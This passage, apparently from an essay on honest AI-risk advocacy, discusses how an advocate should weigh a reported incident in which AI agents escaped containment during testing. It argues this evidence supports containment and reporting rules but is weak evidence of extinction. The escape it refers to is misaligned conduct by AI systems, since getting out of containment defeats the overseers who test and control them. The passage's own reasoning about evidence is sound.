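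An advocate who cites the break-in is informing people if it is evidence for what she says and proposes. It strongly supports rules about how companies contain agents during tests and how quickly they report failures. It somewhat supports the claim that companies may lose control of more capable systems. It is weak evidence that AI will kill everyone, and an advocate who describes it as a narrow escape from extinction is exploiting fear. It would be worse if she had known in June that the agents could get out and had kept quiet because an incident would help her campaign.

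She should also count reassuring news as evidence. By the rule Ruth and Daniel used, an escape can raise an advocate's estimate of the risk only if a period without one would lower it. If she publicises every incident and says after each quiet year that the danger is merely hidden, her audience cannot learn from her that the risk is smaller than she thought.
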